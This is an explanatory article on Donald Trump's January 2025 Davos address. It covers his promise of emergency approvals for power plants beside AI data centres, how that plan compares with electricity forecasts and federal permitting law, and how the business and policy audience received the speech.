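# Donald Trump's January 2025 address to Davos and his plan to power AI data centres

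## What did Trump tell Davos about AI?

On 23 January 2025, three days after the start of his second term, US President Donald Trump addressed the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, by video from the White House. He promised to make the United States the "world capital" of artificial intelligence (AI). Answering questions afterwards, he said technology companies would build power plants next to their data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI systems, and that he would use emergency powers to approve the plants quickly. AI took up a small part of the session, and Trump spent far longer on taxes, trade, regulation and the war in Ukraine.

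The World Economic Forum is a Swiss not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva and founded in 1971. *Davos Discourse 1* (2025) describes it as working with political, business and academic leaders "to shape global, regional and industry agendas". It gathers them in Davos every January. The 2025 meeting ran from 20 to 24 January under the theme "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age". Trump's audience numbered around 3,000, according to the Forum's *World Leaders Outline Bold Visions for Future at Annual Meeting 2025* (2025). Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, introduced him. Trump began at 11:06 a.m. Washington time, just after 5 p.m. in Davos. He gave a prepared speech, then took questions from four company heads and Børge Brende, the Forum's president.

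### The first four days

Much of what Trump said about AI that day drew on actions he had taken since Monday. On 20 January, inauguration day, he declared a national energy emergency in *Executive Order 14156* (2025). He instructed federal agencies to use "any lawful emergency authorities available to them" to speed up energy production and build energy infrastructure faster. The order's definition of energy included oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals, but not wind or sunlight. The words "artificial intelligence" and "data center" do not appear in the order. The closest passage is a warning about the energy required "to power the next generation of technology".

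Behr and Kirkland (2025), in *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense*, nonetheless saw the growth of the technology industry as a main concern of the order. They were also more specific than Trump about the shortage. The United States already produced more oil and exported more natural gas than any other country, but it lacked enough power plants and pipelines to meet the rising demand for electricity. Trump later extended the emergency for a second year in a Federal Register notice (2026).

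Also on 20 January, Trump revoked the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda, most of them unrelated to AI, that he cancelled in *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Biden's October 2023 order required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety to give the government their safety-test results before release, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). Agencies had by then finished most of the studies Biden had asked for. O'Brien and Parvini's *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (2025) described the duty to share information as the only major part still in force when Trump repealed the order.

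On the afternoon of 21 January, Trump launched Stargate at the White House alongside Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

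Son told Trump that the partners would not have decided to invest if he had lost the election, but construction had begun before he took office. In the transcript of the launch, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Ellison says that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Texas, and that the number would rise to 20.

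Trump signed the week's last AI measure, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), a few hours after the Davos speech. The official record, *Remarks at a Document Signing Ceremony and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), shows that the ceremony began at 3:10 p.m. on 23 January. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and told them to find and undo anything agencies had done under Biden's repealed order that stood in the way of that policy. He also had the White House budget office revise two memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI. O'Brien and Parvini explain that the Biden administration had told agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or else stop using them.

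Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, called the new order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. The order does not mention energy. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, introduced it with the phrase from that morning's speech. Axios (2025) quoted him as saying the policy was "to make America the world capital in artificial intelligence".

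### AI in the prepared speech

Trump described his data-centre plan while answering questions after his prepared speech at Davos. The official transcript, Trump's *Remarks to the World Economic Forum* (2025), covers the whole session. The Forum's AI-generated transcript, *Davos 2025* (2025), stops at the end of the speech and so omits the plan.

Trump mentioned AI twice in the prepared speech, first in a passage on fossil fuels. He recalled the energy emergency, which he said would "unlock the liquid gold under our feet", and claimed that the United States had more oil and gas than any other country. Using it, he said, would lower the price of almost everything and make the country a manufacturing superpower and "the world capital of artificial intelligence and crypto". He did not explain further how the country would get there, or mention chips, researchers or AI companies. He also left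 out electricity, which connects fuel to AI. Power plants must burn gas before data centres can use its energy, and oil generates very little of America's power.

A few minutes later Trump turned to foreign and domestic investment. SoftBank had promised between $100 billion and $200 billion "because of the election result", he said, and two days earlier Oracle, SoftBank and OpenAI had announced "a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure". OpenAI had described the sum as an intended investment over four years, but Trump mentioned neither qualification before moving on to Saudi Arabia.

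Directly after the "world capital" sentence, Trump announced "the largest deregulation campaign in history" and promised to remove ten old regulations for every new one. He was talking about federal regulation in general and its cost to the average household, and did not apply the pledge to AI specifically. When he put the pledge into an order eight days later, it covered any new rule or guidance that an agency issued, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches Massive 10-to-1 Deregulation Initiative* (2025). His promise to AI companies at Davos was faster permission to build.

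### The data-centre plan

Trump made that promise while answering a question about liquefied natural gas, which is gas chilled until it turns liquid so that ships can carry it. The question came from Patrick Pouyanné, who runs the French energy company TotalEnergies, the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas from the United States at the time. Some experts feared that too many export projects would raise American gas prices, and they recommended a pause. Pouyanné asked what Trump thought of a pause, what he would do if prices rose, and whether he would guarantee supplies to Europe.

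Trump gave the guarantee. He then said that in his first term he had got two Louisiana gas plants approved in less than a week, after they had waited more than ten years for environmental permits. He argued that more projects would lower prices, and said he wanted "rapid approvals". He said the country would give very rapid approvals, "like with the AI plants", meaning data centres. He talked about data centres for the rest of his answer and did not return to exports.

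Trump said the country needed "double the energy we currently have" if AI was to grow as large as he wanted. He gave no source for this figure and no date. He presumably meant electricity, since he was talking about generating plants, though "energy" would also include petrol and heating fuel.

Trump had used the figure before Davos. Benzinga's *Trump Left Shocked By Power-Hungry AI, Tells Elon Musk* reported that he told Musk in an August 2024 interview that AI "requires twice the energy that the country already produces". He then said that the country would need "almost double what we produce now". The first statement means that AI alone would use twice today's output, while the second covers the whole country's needs. The Davos wording is closer to the second but does not rule out the first. Trump was still making the claim in July 2026, when PolitiFact compared it with projections that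 were far lower. Gizmodo reported that he said on a podcast before the election that he had grasped how much electricity AI needs at a dinner at Sacks's home, among what he called "geniuses from Silicon Valley".

Trump wanted so much electricity because of competition. He said AI would be "very competitive with China and others" but did not elaborate. The World Economic Forum's summary of the session, *Trump to global CEOs at Davos 2025* (2025), ends the quotation before the word "China".

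Trump proposed that each company generate its own electricity. He said he had told developers to build a generating plant "right next to your plant as a separate building, connected", an arrangement the power industry calls co-location. A company that did so would not "have to hook into the grid", the public network of power lines, or worry about a utility, the company that normally supplies power to an area. Trump called the grid old and open to attack. If someone took it out, a data centre that relied on it would have no electricity.

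Trump told companies that they did not have to connect to the grid, so a data centre with both its own plant and a grid connection would fit what he described. Argus Media's *Trump touts off-grid gas, coal for AI data centers* (2025) interpreted his remarks more narrowly, to mean plants with no grid connection at all.

Trump said companies could use "anything they want" as fuel, and he talked about gas, oil and coal. He was particularly interested in coal as a backup. He explained that a gas plant depends on a pipeline, which can fail or be blown up, so some American companies kept a pile of coal beside the plant for emergencies. He recommended this because "nothing can destroy coal—not the weather, not a bomb", and he thought it would add little to the cost. He did not mention nuclear, solar or wind power.

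Trump said he would issue emergency declarations so that companies could start building "almost immediately". "Under emergency declaration, I can get the approvals done myself", he said, without "years of waiting". He did not say which permits he meant or which law would let him grant them. His order of 20 January does not settle either question. In it he told agencies to use whatever lawful powers they already had, and he approved no plant himself.

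Finally, Trump took credit for the plan, calling it "largely my idea, because nobody thought this was possible". He said the developers had answered, "Wow, you're kidding." His claim is historically wrong, because Biden had signed an order on the same subject nine days before the speech. According to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq, the order directed officials to find federal land where companies could build AI data centres, and further land for clean power plants to serve them, aiming to have both running by the end of 2027.

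Trump knew of Biden's order. When a reporter asked him about it at the Stargate launch, he said he would keep it. Companies had been pursuing the idea too. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission, declined to approve an arrangement for an existing power plant to sell more electricity directly to a data centre, according to the law firm Pillsbury's review of Trump's first week. Trump repeated his claim at Davos in 2026, telling the audience, "I came up with the idea" (Fortune, 2026).

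Trump had already made the core of this offer two days earlier, at the Stargate launch. He said there that he would "help a lot through emergency declarations, because we have an emergency", and that companies would generate electricity "at their own plants, if they want". As at Davos, he named China as the competitor. In the Davos address he added the doubling of the energy supply, the independence from the grid, the use of coal and the claim that the idea was his.

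### What the others asked

The remaining questions were about business and foreign policy. Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone raised European complaints about regulation, and Brian Moynihan of Bank of America asked how the week's many executive orders would affect growth, inflation and share prices. Ana Botín of the Spanish bank Santander asked about Trump's priorities for deregulation. Brende asked about relations with China and the prospects for peace in Ukraine. AI is one of 36 entries in the government's subject index to Trump's remarks.

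Nobody asked Trump about AI, and he said nothing about its risks or about making it safe. He also didn't mention that he had repealed Biden's order on AI or that he would sign his own that afternoon. Earlier in the session he had called China a rival in AI, but when Brende asked him about China, he talked about the trade deficit, Covid-19, Ukraine and nuclear weapons.

At the meeting, a cardinal read out a letter to Schwab in which Pope Francis warned that AI's ability to imitate human work could worsen a "crisis of truth in public discourse". The pope asked governments and businesses to be vigilant. The World Economic Forum reported the letter and Trump's speech in the same press release.

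## Could emergency powers and on-site power plants deliver what he promised?

Emergency powers and on-site power plants could deliver only part of what he promised. A company can run a data centre from its own power plant, which may save years of waiting for a grid connection. But forecasters expect AI to need far less than a doubling of America's electricity. The national energy emergency also doesn't let a president approve a power plant, because states and localities issue most of the permits.

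### Twice the energy

If "energy" means electricity, Trump's doubling would require about 490 gigawatts of additional average output. American power plants generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. One gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 terawatt-hours, so the plants averaged about 490 gigawatts.

A month before Davos, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated that US data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected that they would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. The range is wide because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would install or how hard they would run them. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency forecast that US data centres would use about 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, for a total of roughly 420.

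| | Terawatt-hours a year | Average gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| All US generation, 2024 | 4,300 | 491 |
| Data centres, 2023 | 176 | 20 |
| Data centres, 2028 (Berkeley, low) | 325 | 37 |
| Data centres, 2028 (Berkeley, high) | 580 | 66 |
| Data centres, 2030 (International Energy Agency) | 420 | 48 |
| Extra electricity needed to double output | 4,300 | 491 |

Even Berkeley's high figure is only about 400 terawatt-hours above the 2023 level, less than a tenth of what Trump asked for. In a July 2025 study of the grid, his own Energy Department assumed a similar increase, with data centres adding about 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030.

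The best argument for Trump's figure is compound growth. In Berkeley's high case, demand grows by about 27% a year. If it kept growing at that rate after 2028, by about 2037 data centres would have added demand equal to the whole country's 2024 electricity output. Berkeley did not project that far, and growth at that pace would run into shortages of turbines, power lines and builders. Trump gave no date, so nobody can rule out his figure in the long run, but for the 2020s it is at least ten times the growth these forecasters expected.

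Forecasts for the next few years are also uncertain. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., had first planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of extra supply. Analysts at the bank Jefferies thought it might now need as little as 630, because local utilities had cut their forecasts for data centres and other large users. Developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project, which makes demand look larger than it is.

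### How an on-site power plant works

Most data centres take electricity from the grid and keep diesel generators for power cuts. Before a large new one can open, the local utility has to work out whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and it often has to build more. New power plants wait in a separate queue. Berkeley found that a typical plant completed in 2023 had taken about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. A data centre that has its own plant and no grid connection avoids both waits. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a company may be willing to pay more for electricity that arrives sooner.

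A data centre with its own power plant will pay more for electricity than one on the grid, mainly because it needs spare turbines. If it uses one gigawatt and each turbine produces 250 megawatts, four turbines are enough when all of them are working. But one may fail while another is being serviced, so a careful owner buys six, which is 50% more capacity than the data centre uses. On the grid, thousands of plants back one another up, so each customer pays for only a small share of the reserve.

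Turbines are also hard to get. By 2025 the few companies that make the largest ones had years of orders to fill, so a new buyer could expect delivery towards the end of the decade. An emergency declaration does not shorten that wait. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner but generally burn more gas for each unit of electricity.

An efficient one-gigawatt gas plant burns roughly 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, so in practice it needs a large pipeline. Trump proposed keeping a pile of coal on site in case the pipeline broke, but a gas turbine cannot burn coal. Coal needs a boiler and a steam turbine, in effect a second power plant, so the backup would cost far more than Trump suggested. Owners who want a reserve fuel on site usually store oil, which many gas turbines can burn. Stored coal is also vulnerable to weather. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey soaked the coal at the W.A. Parish plant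 near Houston, and the owner switched two units to gas.

On-site gas turbines pollute the air for people living nearby. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began running gas turbines at its Memphis data centre in 2024. The county health department gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

For these reasons, many companies that build their own plants still want a grid connection. It gives them a cheaper reserve than idle turbines and lets them sell electricity they don't need. It also steadies the supply, because the load from AI training can jump or drop within seconds and a single small plant can't easily match it without batteries. Some companies run on their own turbines only until the utility connects them.

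### The Susquehanna case

Factories have generated their own electricity for more than a century, and technology companies were applying the idea to AI well before Trump called it "largely my idea". In the best-known case, Amazon bought a data-centre site next to Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant in March 2024, paying $650 million to Talen Energy, the plant's majority owner. PJM then asked FERC to approve an amended contract to let the plant supply the site directly with 480 megawatts instead of 300.

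FERC rejected the amendment in November 2024 by two votes to one. The majority, Mark Christie and Lindsay See, found that PJM had not shown why the deal needed special terms. Two utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, had argued that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying its share, and that other customers could have to pay up to $140 million a year. FERC's chairman at the time, Willie Phillips, dissented, saying he thought the decision created an obstacle for an industry important to national security.

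On 15 January 2025, eight days before the Davos speech, Talen asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision, Utility Dive reported. In June 2025, before the court had ruled, Talen and Amazon announced a larger deal, for up to 1,920 megawatts, under which the electricity would travel over the grid in the ordinary way.

Christie, whom Trump made chairman of FERC that January, supported on-site power if developers put data centres next to new plants, according to Utility Dive. He worried that deals with existing plants would take "big dispatchable resources out of the supply stack", meaning large plants that operators can turn up when needed.

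Trump was proposing new plants, so his plan avoided the main objection to the Susquehanna deal. In a region with 100 gigawatts of supply, a data centre that takes one gigawatt from an existing plant leaves 99 for everyone else, and somebody has to build a replacement. If the data centre brings a new one-gigawatt plant, everyone else still has 100. A new plant can still burden other users if the data centre relies on the grid whenever the plant fails, because the grid then needs a reserve for it.

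### What the emergency unlocks

At Davos Trump said he could get approvals done himself. His legal basis was the National Emergencies Act, under which he had declared the energy emergency. The act sets out how a president declares an emergency, but the specific emergency powers are in other laws, and a president has to name the ones he means to use. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, has counted 150 provisions that a declaration may make available.

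*One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) explains why declaring an emergency is much easier than using the powers that come with it. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency or require the president to prove that one exists. Congress can end it against his wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. But the laws that grant the emergency powers often have conditions of their own, and judges can check whether the government has met them.

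Few of those laws cover the permits that a gas-fired power plant needs. In many states, a utility commission or siting board decides whether a company may build the plant. A county or city decides whether the land can be used for one. The federal Clean Air Act requires an air permit, but state or local agencies issue it in most of the country. Federal agencies are involved only in certain cases: the Army Corps of Engineers if construction would fill wetlands, the wildlife agencies if a federal decision could harm endangered species, the Interior Department if the site is on land it manages, and FERC if the plant needs a new interstate pipeline. A plant on dry private land beside an existing pipeline may need no approval from a federal agency.

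In his declaration, Trump told agencies to look for emergency shortcuts in the wetlands and endangered-species reviews. That could help a company whose site is partly marsh, but it doesn't affect county zoning votes.

The declaration is also narrower than his promise that companies could use "anything they want" as fuel. Its definition of energy leaves out wind power, solar power and electricity storage. A data centre powered by solar panels and batteries would therefore not qualify for emergency treatment, even though companies can often build these faster than a gas plant.

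The Interior Department adopted that definition when it introduced emergency reviews in April 2025. It cut environmental assessments, the shorter kind of review, from up to a year to about 14 days, and full environmental impact statements from two years to about 28 days. The department met these deadlines. It approved the reopening of a uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing it would use the fast procedure, and finished the full review of a coal-mine expansion in Wyoming in 28 days.

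Kranz's other example is a Utah terminal that loads oil onto trains. All three projects supply or move fuel, and none is a power plant. Kranz thinks the reviews rest on "shaky legal ground", partly because the rule behind them allows shortcuts only for what is necessary to deal with an immediate emergency. It is hard to argue that a mine that had been idle since 1988 meets that test.

### Keeping old coal plants open

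The government has used emergency power most forcefully under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which gives that power to the energy secretary rather than the president. The secretary can order a plant to run in wartime, or when a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating plants causes an emergency. The secretary does not need a presidential declaration to issue an order, and a declaration is not enough on its own to justify one.

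The department had mostly used this power for short crises. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 emergencies since 2000 in which the department used it, 23 of them caused by weather. Kranz found that the department issued eight orders between 2020 and 2024. Each lasted one to four days and followed a request from a plant owner, grid operator or transmission company.

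In May 2025 the department began using the power differently. Eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open without a formal request from anyone. He renewed the order about every three months and issued similar ones for other ageing plants. By January 2026 the orders covered more than 3.5 gigawatts of coal power, well under 1% of the country's generating capacity. Wright justified the first Campbell renewal partly by citing the "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI".

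Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups sued. On 11 September 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously for them in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that Section 202(c) applies when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity and that risk "calls for immediate action by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states".

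Pillard read "emergency" to mean a substantial shortfall that needs immediate action. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities plan together, and 202(b) lets them ask FERC to order a connection. Congress put the department's power to act alone after both, which suggested to her that it was a last resort. She also pointed out that states have decided for almost a century which power plants to build and which to shut, while the department's reading would let it choose its preferred plants in any state and skip the state's planning.

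Michigan's regulator and the regional grid operator, MISO, had both approved Campbell's closure after finding that its replacements would more than make up for the lost electricity. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the court found that the department had pointed to the "mere possibility" of a shortfall without detailing how severe or likely it was, or when and where it might happen.

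The ruling concerned an old plant that its owner wanted to close. The court did not consider new plants that their owners want to open, which are what Trump had promised. Its reasoning still poses a problem for his promise because it leaves decisions about building plants to the states. Even without the ruling, Section 202(c) would be a poor tool for getting plants built, since it lets the department order temporary operation or connection and a plant takes years to build.

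On 26 October, the government asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges were wrong to make the department defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states backed the request a week later. Without waiting for an answer, Wright issued a seventh Campbell order on 13 November, which runs until 12 February 2027. *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Bridge Michigan, called this defiance of the court. The judges had struck down only the first order, which expired in August 2025, but the new one depends on the same broad view of the law that they rejected. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the plant's owner had by then spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

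### Is the shortage an emergency?

The administration argues that waiting for certainty would be reckless. Its lawyer, Robert Stander, told the judges that the secretary "is not required to wait for a blackout to happen", S&P Global reported. He said Congress had left it to the secretary to decide how much risk was too much. The Department of Energy also pointed to the summer of 2025, when MISO issued alerts on more than 40 of 69 days because of extreme weather, high demand, plant breakdowns and limits on its power lines.

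After the ruling, a department spokesperson said the emergency orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. Campbell had supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from 21 January to 1 February 2026, during severe winter storms, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). This shows that the plant was useful in the storms, but not that it prevented blackouts, because other plants might have replaced its output at a higher price. At the other extreme, Earthjustice, a law group that represented some of the challengers, claims in *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) that nobody needed Campbell's electricity at any point in the year.

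Evidence of a shortage is stronger further east. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power* that PJM fell short of its target for reserve power as data centres multiplied. Plant owners do their maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand usually falls. Souder (2026), who runs PJM's system operations, wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that these seasons no longer bring the relief they once did, partly because demand from data centres changes so little over the year.

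In October 2026, unusually warm weather arrived while many power plants and power lines were out of service for maintenance. PJM asked for an emergency order on 11 October, and Wright granted one for 13 to 16 October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) says PJM could call on backup generators as a last resort, around the point when it would otherwise have to cut customers off. PJM's *Operations Update* (2026) adds that PJM could tell data centres to switch to their own backup power and let power plants run beyond the limits in their operating permits. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records that the department had issued a similar order on data centres' generators for six days in January, also at PJM's request.

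These orders seem much closer to what the D.C. Circuit meant by an emergency, because a grid operator asked for help with a particular danger and the help lasted less than a week. PJM can now order AI companies to use their on-site power to keep the grid from failing. Trump did not mention this use at Davos, where he offered on-site power to the companies as protection from a failing grid. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation.

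## How did business and policy audiences receive the speech?

The Davos audience was unusually large. It applauded Trump when he appeared but was divided afterwards, mainly over tariffs and Europe. General news outlets treated AI as a minor theme, while the energy and data-centre press gave much more attention to the plan for on-site power plants. AI safety researchers seem to have published almost nothing about the speech.

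### In the hall

A long queue formed outside the main hall half an hour before Trump spoke. An Indian businessman who had been coming to Davos for 30 years told the French news agency AFP that he had seen such a queue only twice before, for Trump's speeches in 2018 and 2020. AFP's report, *Between laughs and 'disaster', Trump divides Davos* (The Star, 2025), describes an overflow room for those who could not get in. The audience in the hall included Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund.

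The crowd applauded loudly and took photographs when Trump appeared on the giant screens. People laughed when he said he would ask Saudi Arabia's crown prince to raise a planned $600 billion investment in the United States to $1 trillion. The official transcript, *Remarks to the World Economic Forum*, records another laugh when Schwarzman opened the questions by telling Trump that the crown prince would be "really glad you gave this speech today".

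Other passages were received less well. The Associated Press reported "pockets of laughter and a few moans". Maciulis (2025), in *Davos Dispatch Day 5* for the news company GZERO Media, wrote that the crowd was the biggest he had seen in the hall that week. He found it quiet and attentive, apart from a laugh or groan when Trump said the European Union treated America unfairly, and when he insisted that China's president had telephoned him first. Kelso (2025), Sky News's business correspondent, wrote in *Davos delegates leave World Economic Forum under no illusion of Trump disruption* that the central bankers and ministers "shifted in their seats" as Trump offered companies low taxes if they made their products in America and tariffs if they did not.

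When Trump finished his prepared remarks, Brende told him that the applause had probably carried to the White House, but Maciulis wrote that it was barely audible in the hallway outside. AFP described enthusiastic applause at the start, so the audience's enthusiasm may have faded during the 15 minutes that Trump spoke.

Delegates who spoke on the record afterwards were mostly cautious. Stuart Eizenstat, a former US ambassador to the European Union, said Trump's forcefulness helped explain why he had won the election, whether or not people agreed with him. Daniel Signorelli, who runs a skincare company, said some of Trump's statements were "just not true" but others had some truth in them, and that most people were taking "a wait-and-see approach". Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, defended free trade and said European governments would have to discuss how to handle Trump's message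 on tariffs.

Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, was angry that people had laughed at the Saudi remark. She said the business community had "absolutely fallen in love with what he is offering". The harshest critics spoke anonymously. The Star reported that one American businessman called the speech a "disaster" and said Trump believed the misinformation around him. Executives whose companies depend on decisions in Washington had good reason to keep such opinions private, so the on-the-record comments probably make the audience sound friendlier than it was.

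The executives who questioned Trump on stage were friendlier still. Three of the four congratulated him, and Botín said "we very much welcome your focus on deregulation and reducing bureaucracy". Moynihan was more guarded, saying that people in Davos had many questions about what that week's executive orders meant. Trump then accused Moynihan's bank of turning away conservative customers. Moynihan did not argue, but passed on greetings from the president of FIFA, football's governing body, and thanked Trump for bringing the World Cup to the United States.

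### What the general press covered

The general press concentrated on trade and the economy. The main Associated Press story, which PBS NewsHour ran as *Trump promises tax cuts and threatens tariffs* (2025), led with taxes and tariffs. Reuters put oil prices, interest rates and taxes in its headline, and The Express Tribune ran the story as *Trump urges lower oil prices, interest rates, taxes at Davos* (2025). Semafor's *Davos watches Trump call as US politics overshadows annual forum* (2025) gave Stargate one sentence and left out the power plants. The World Economic Forum's press release that day, in its account of the speech, mentioned AI only alongside cryptocurrency as an industry that would benefit from American oil and gas.

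On CNN before the speech, the economic analyst Rana Foroohar predicted that Trump would talk a lot about AI and America's lead in technology. Neither she nor her two colleagues mentioned AI when they discussed the speech immediately afterward in CNN's *Trump Delivers Virtual Address To World Economic Forum* (2025). Foroohar said Trump was using access to American consumers as a bargaining chip and treating US technology companies as national champions. Ron Brownstein thought those companies were already getting a return on the money they had put into the inauguration, because Trump had attacked European regulators on their behalf. David Sanger noted that Trump had discussed China almost entirely in terms of trade and had not mentioned Taiwan.

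The power plan got little attention, probably because tariffs threatened many of the companies in the room, while the plan applied only to data centres in the United States and came up halfway through an answer about gas exports. Delegates were also worried about trade before Trump spoke. In a survey the World Economic Forum had already published, 68% of chief economists expected very significant changes to US trade policy, and 94% expected inflation to rise under Trump. Almost half still expected his presidency to help growth in the short term.

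### Responses to the power plan

The trade press treated the plan as the main news. Utility Dive, which covers the electricity industry, opened its report with Trump's promise to speed up power plants for AI data centres, and Argus Media put the idea in its headline. Coverage in E&E News, which reports on energy and environmental policy, was closer to that of the general press. Its article, *Trump tells Davos* (Schonhardt, 2025), began with Trump's argument that fossil fuels and fewer environmental rules would help the companies listening to him.

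Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, also led with the plan but rejected Trump's claim that AI needed the country to double its energy. It said that "even the rosiest" predictions for data centres fell far short of that. Those predictions predated Stargate, so it estimated the project's demand from an earlier OpenAI proposal for sites that would each cost $100 billion and draw five gigawatts. At that price, Stargate's $500 billion would pay for sites drawing 25 gigawatts in total, about 2% of the country's 2023 generating capacity of 1,280 gigawatts. Data Center Dynamics also objected to the phrase "clean coal".

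In a note to clients that day, ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm that advises investors, said Trump's remarks appeared to match the views of Mark Christie of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), who supported putting data centres beside new power plants. Christie's support mattered mainly for data centres that would also connect to the grid, where FERC has authority.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, made the sharpest criticism of the plan. Tyson Slocum, who directs its energy programme, said Trump was using a "fake emergency" to rush through coal and gas plants that would raise families' electricity bills, pollute the air and increase greenhouse gas emissions. The effect on bills is less certain than the pollution, because Trump wanted technology companies to build the plants themselves. Bills could still rise if the new plants drove up the price of gas.

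Public Citizen also said Trump had told Davos that he would not hold the technology industry to any climate targets. Trump had said that companies could use whatever fuel they wanted, but had not mentioned targets for them. Slocum had already called the energy emergency fake when Trump declared it, pointing out in Public Citizen's *Trump’s ‘Energy Emergency’ will Abuse National Security Designations To Rollback Safeguards* that no country had ever produced as much oil and gas as the United States did.

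Arunabha Ghosh, who runs the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian research institute, disagreed with Trump about coal. As he left the hall, he told the Associated Press that energy security "has to be about the fuels of the future". He said renewable power was cheaper than coal in many parts of the world, even after including the cost of storage and keeping the grid stable. This is an argument against coal as a main source of electricity, but it applies less to coal as a backup, which was Trump's proposal, because in an emergency a company cares more about having fuel than about its price.

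American executives in Davos wanted more from the government than quick permits. They said the United States was ahead of China in AI but needed "tech-friendly policies and investment" to keep its lead, according to a Reuters round-up of the week published in the Cyprus Mail. Jared Cohen of the investment bank Goldman Sachs said the outcome depended on whether "they can do the infrastructure build-out alone". The round-up does not date these comments, so the executives may have spoken before they heard Trump's plan.

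### What people had said before the speech

Business leaders had been reacting to Trump all week, and many of the opinions in Davos were about Stargate and his first executive orders. In *WEF* (2025), which the German broadcaster DW published the day before the speech, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis says the new administration will be "encouraging of tech and tech growth" and is taking advice from people who understand the latest research.

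Others DW interviewed were more worried. Harrick Vin, chief technology officer of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, expected Stargate to prompt AI investment in other countries. He also thought regulation would remain important, because careless use of AI could lead to bias and unethical practices. Wamkele Mene, who heads the secretariat of Africa's free-trade area, feared a "race to the bottom" in which investment went to the regions that already had most of it.

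Companies that hoped to sell to Stargate were pleased. Olivier Blum, chief executive of Schneider Electric, which designs cooling systems for data centres with the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC (2025) that AI was giving his company a "massive boost". In the same live blog, Henrik Andersen of the Danish wind-turbine maker Vestas was hopeful about the energy emergency, saying the United States needed "a lot more of everything". The emergency order did not cover wind, and Trump had suspended new leases for wind farms on the day he signed it.

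Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump, said on his social network X that Stargate did not have the money it had promised. Altman replied that Musk was wrong. *It’s ‘Trump Day’ in Davos* (Brady, 2025), a Fortune newsletter from the morning of the speech, called the dispute the first sign of a rift between Musk and the president.

The newsletter also collected chief executives' views of Trump. Al Cook of the diamond company De Beers said the US market had become more attractive but harder to reach. Sebastian Steinhauser of the German software company SAP complained that Europe was adding regulations while Trump had halted new ones. Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs JPMorgan Chase's asset-management business, said many of the first orders were "exactly what you would do to have a very pro-business environment" (Chhabria, 2025, *In quotes*). These executives already wanted deregulation, so Trump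 did not have to persuade them of it at Davos.

### AI risk at the same meeting

Pope Francis's message was the most prominent warning about AI on the day of the speech. He dated it 14 January, before the inauguration, so it was not a reply to Trump. In *Message of the Holy Father to the Executive President*, Francis (2025) argues that a machine can choose between options using fixed criteria or statistics, but only humans can decide "in their hearts". He calls AI a product of human intelligence and considers the word "intelligence" misleading when applied to it.

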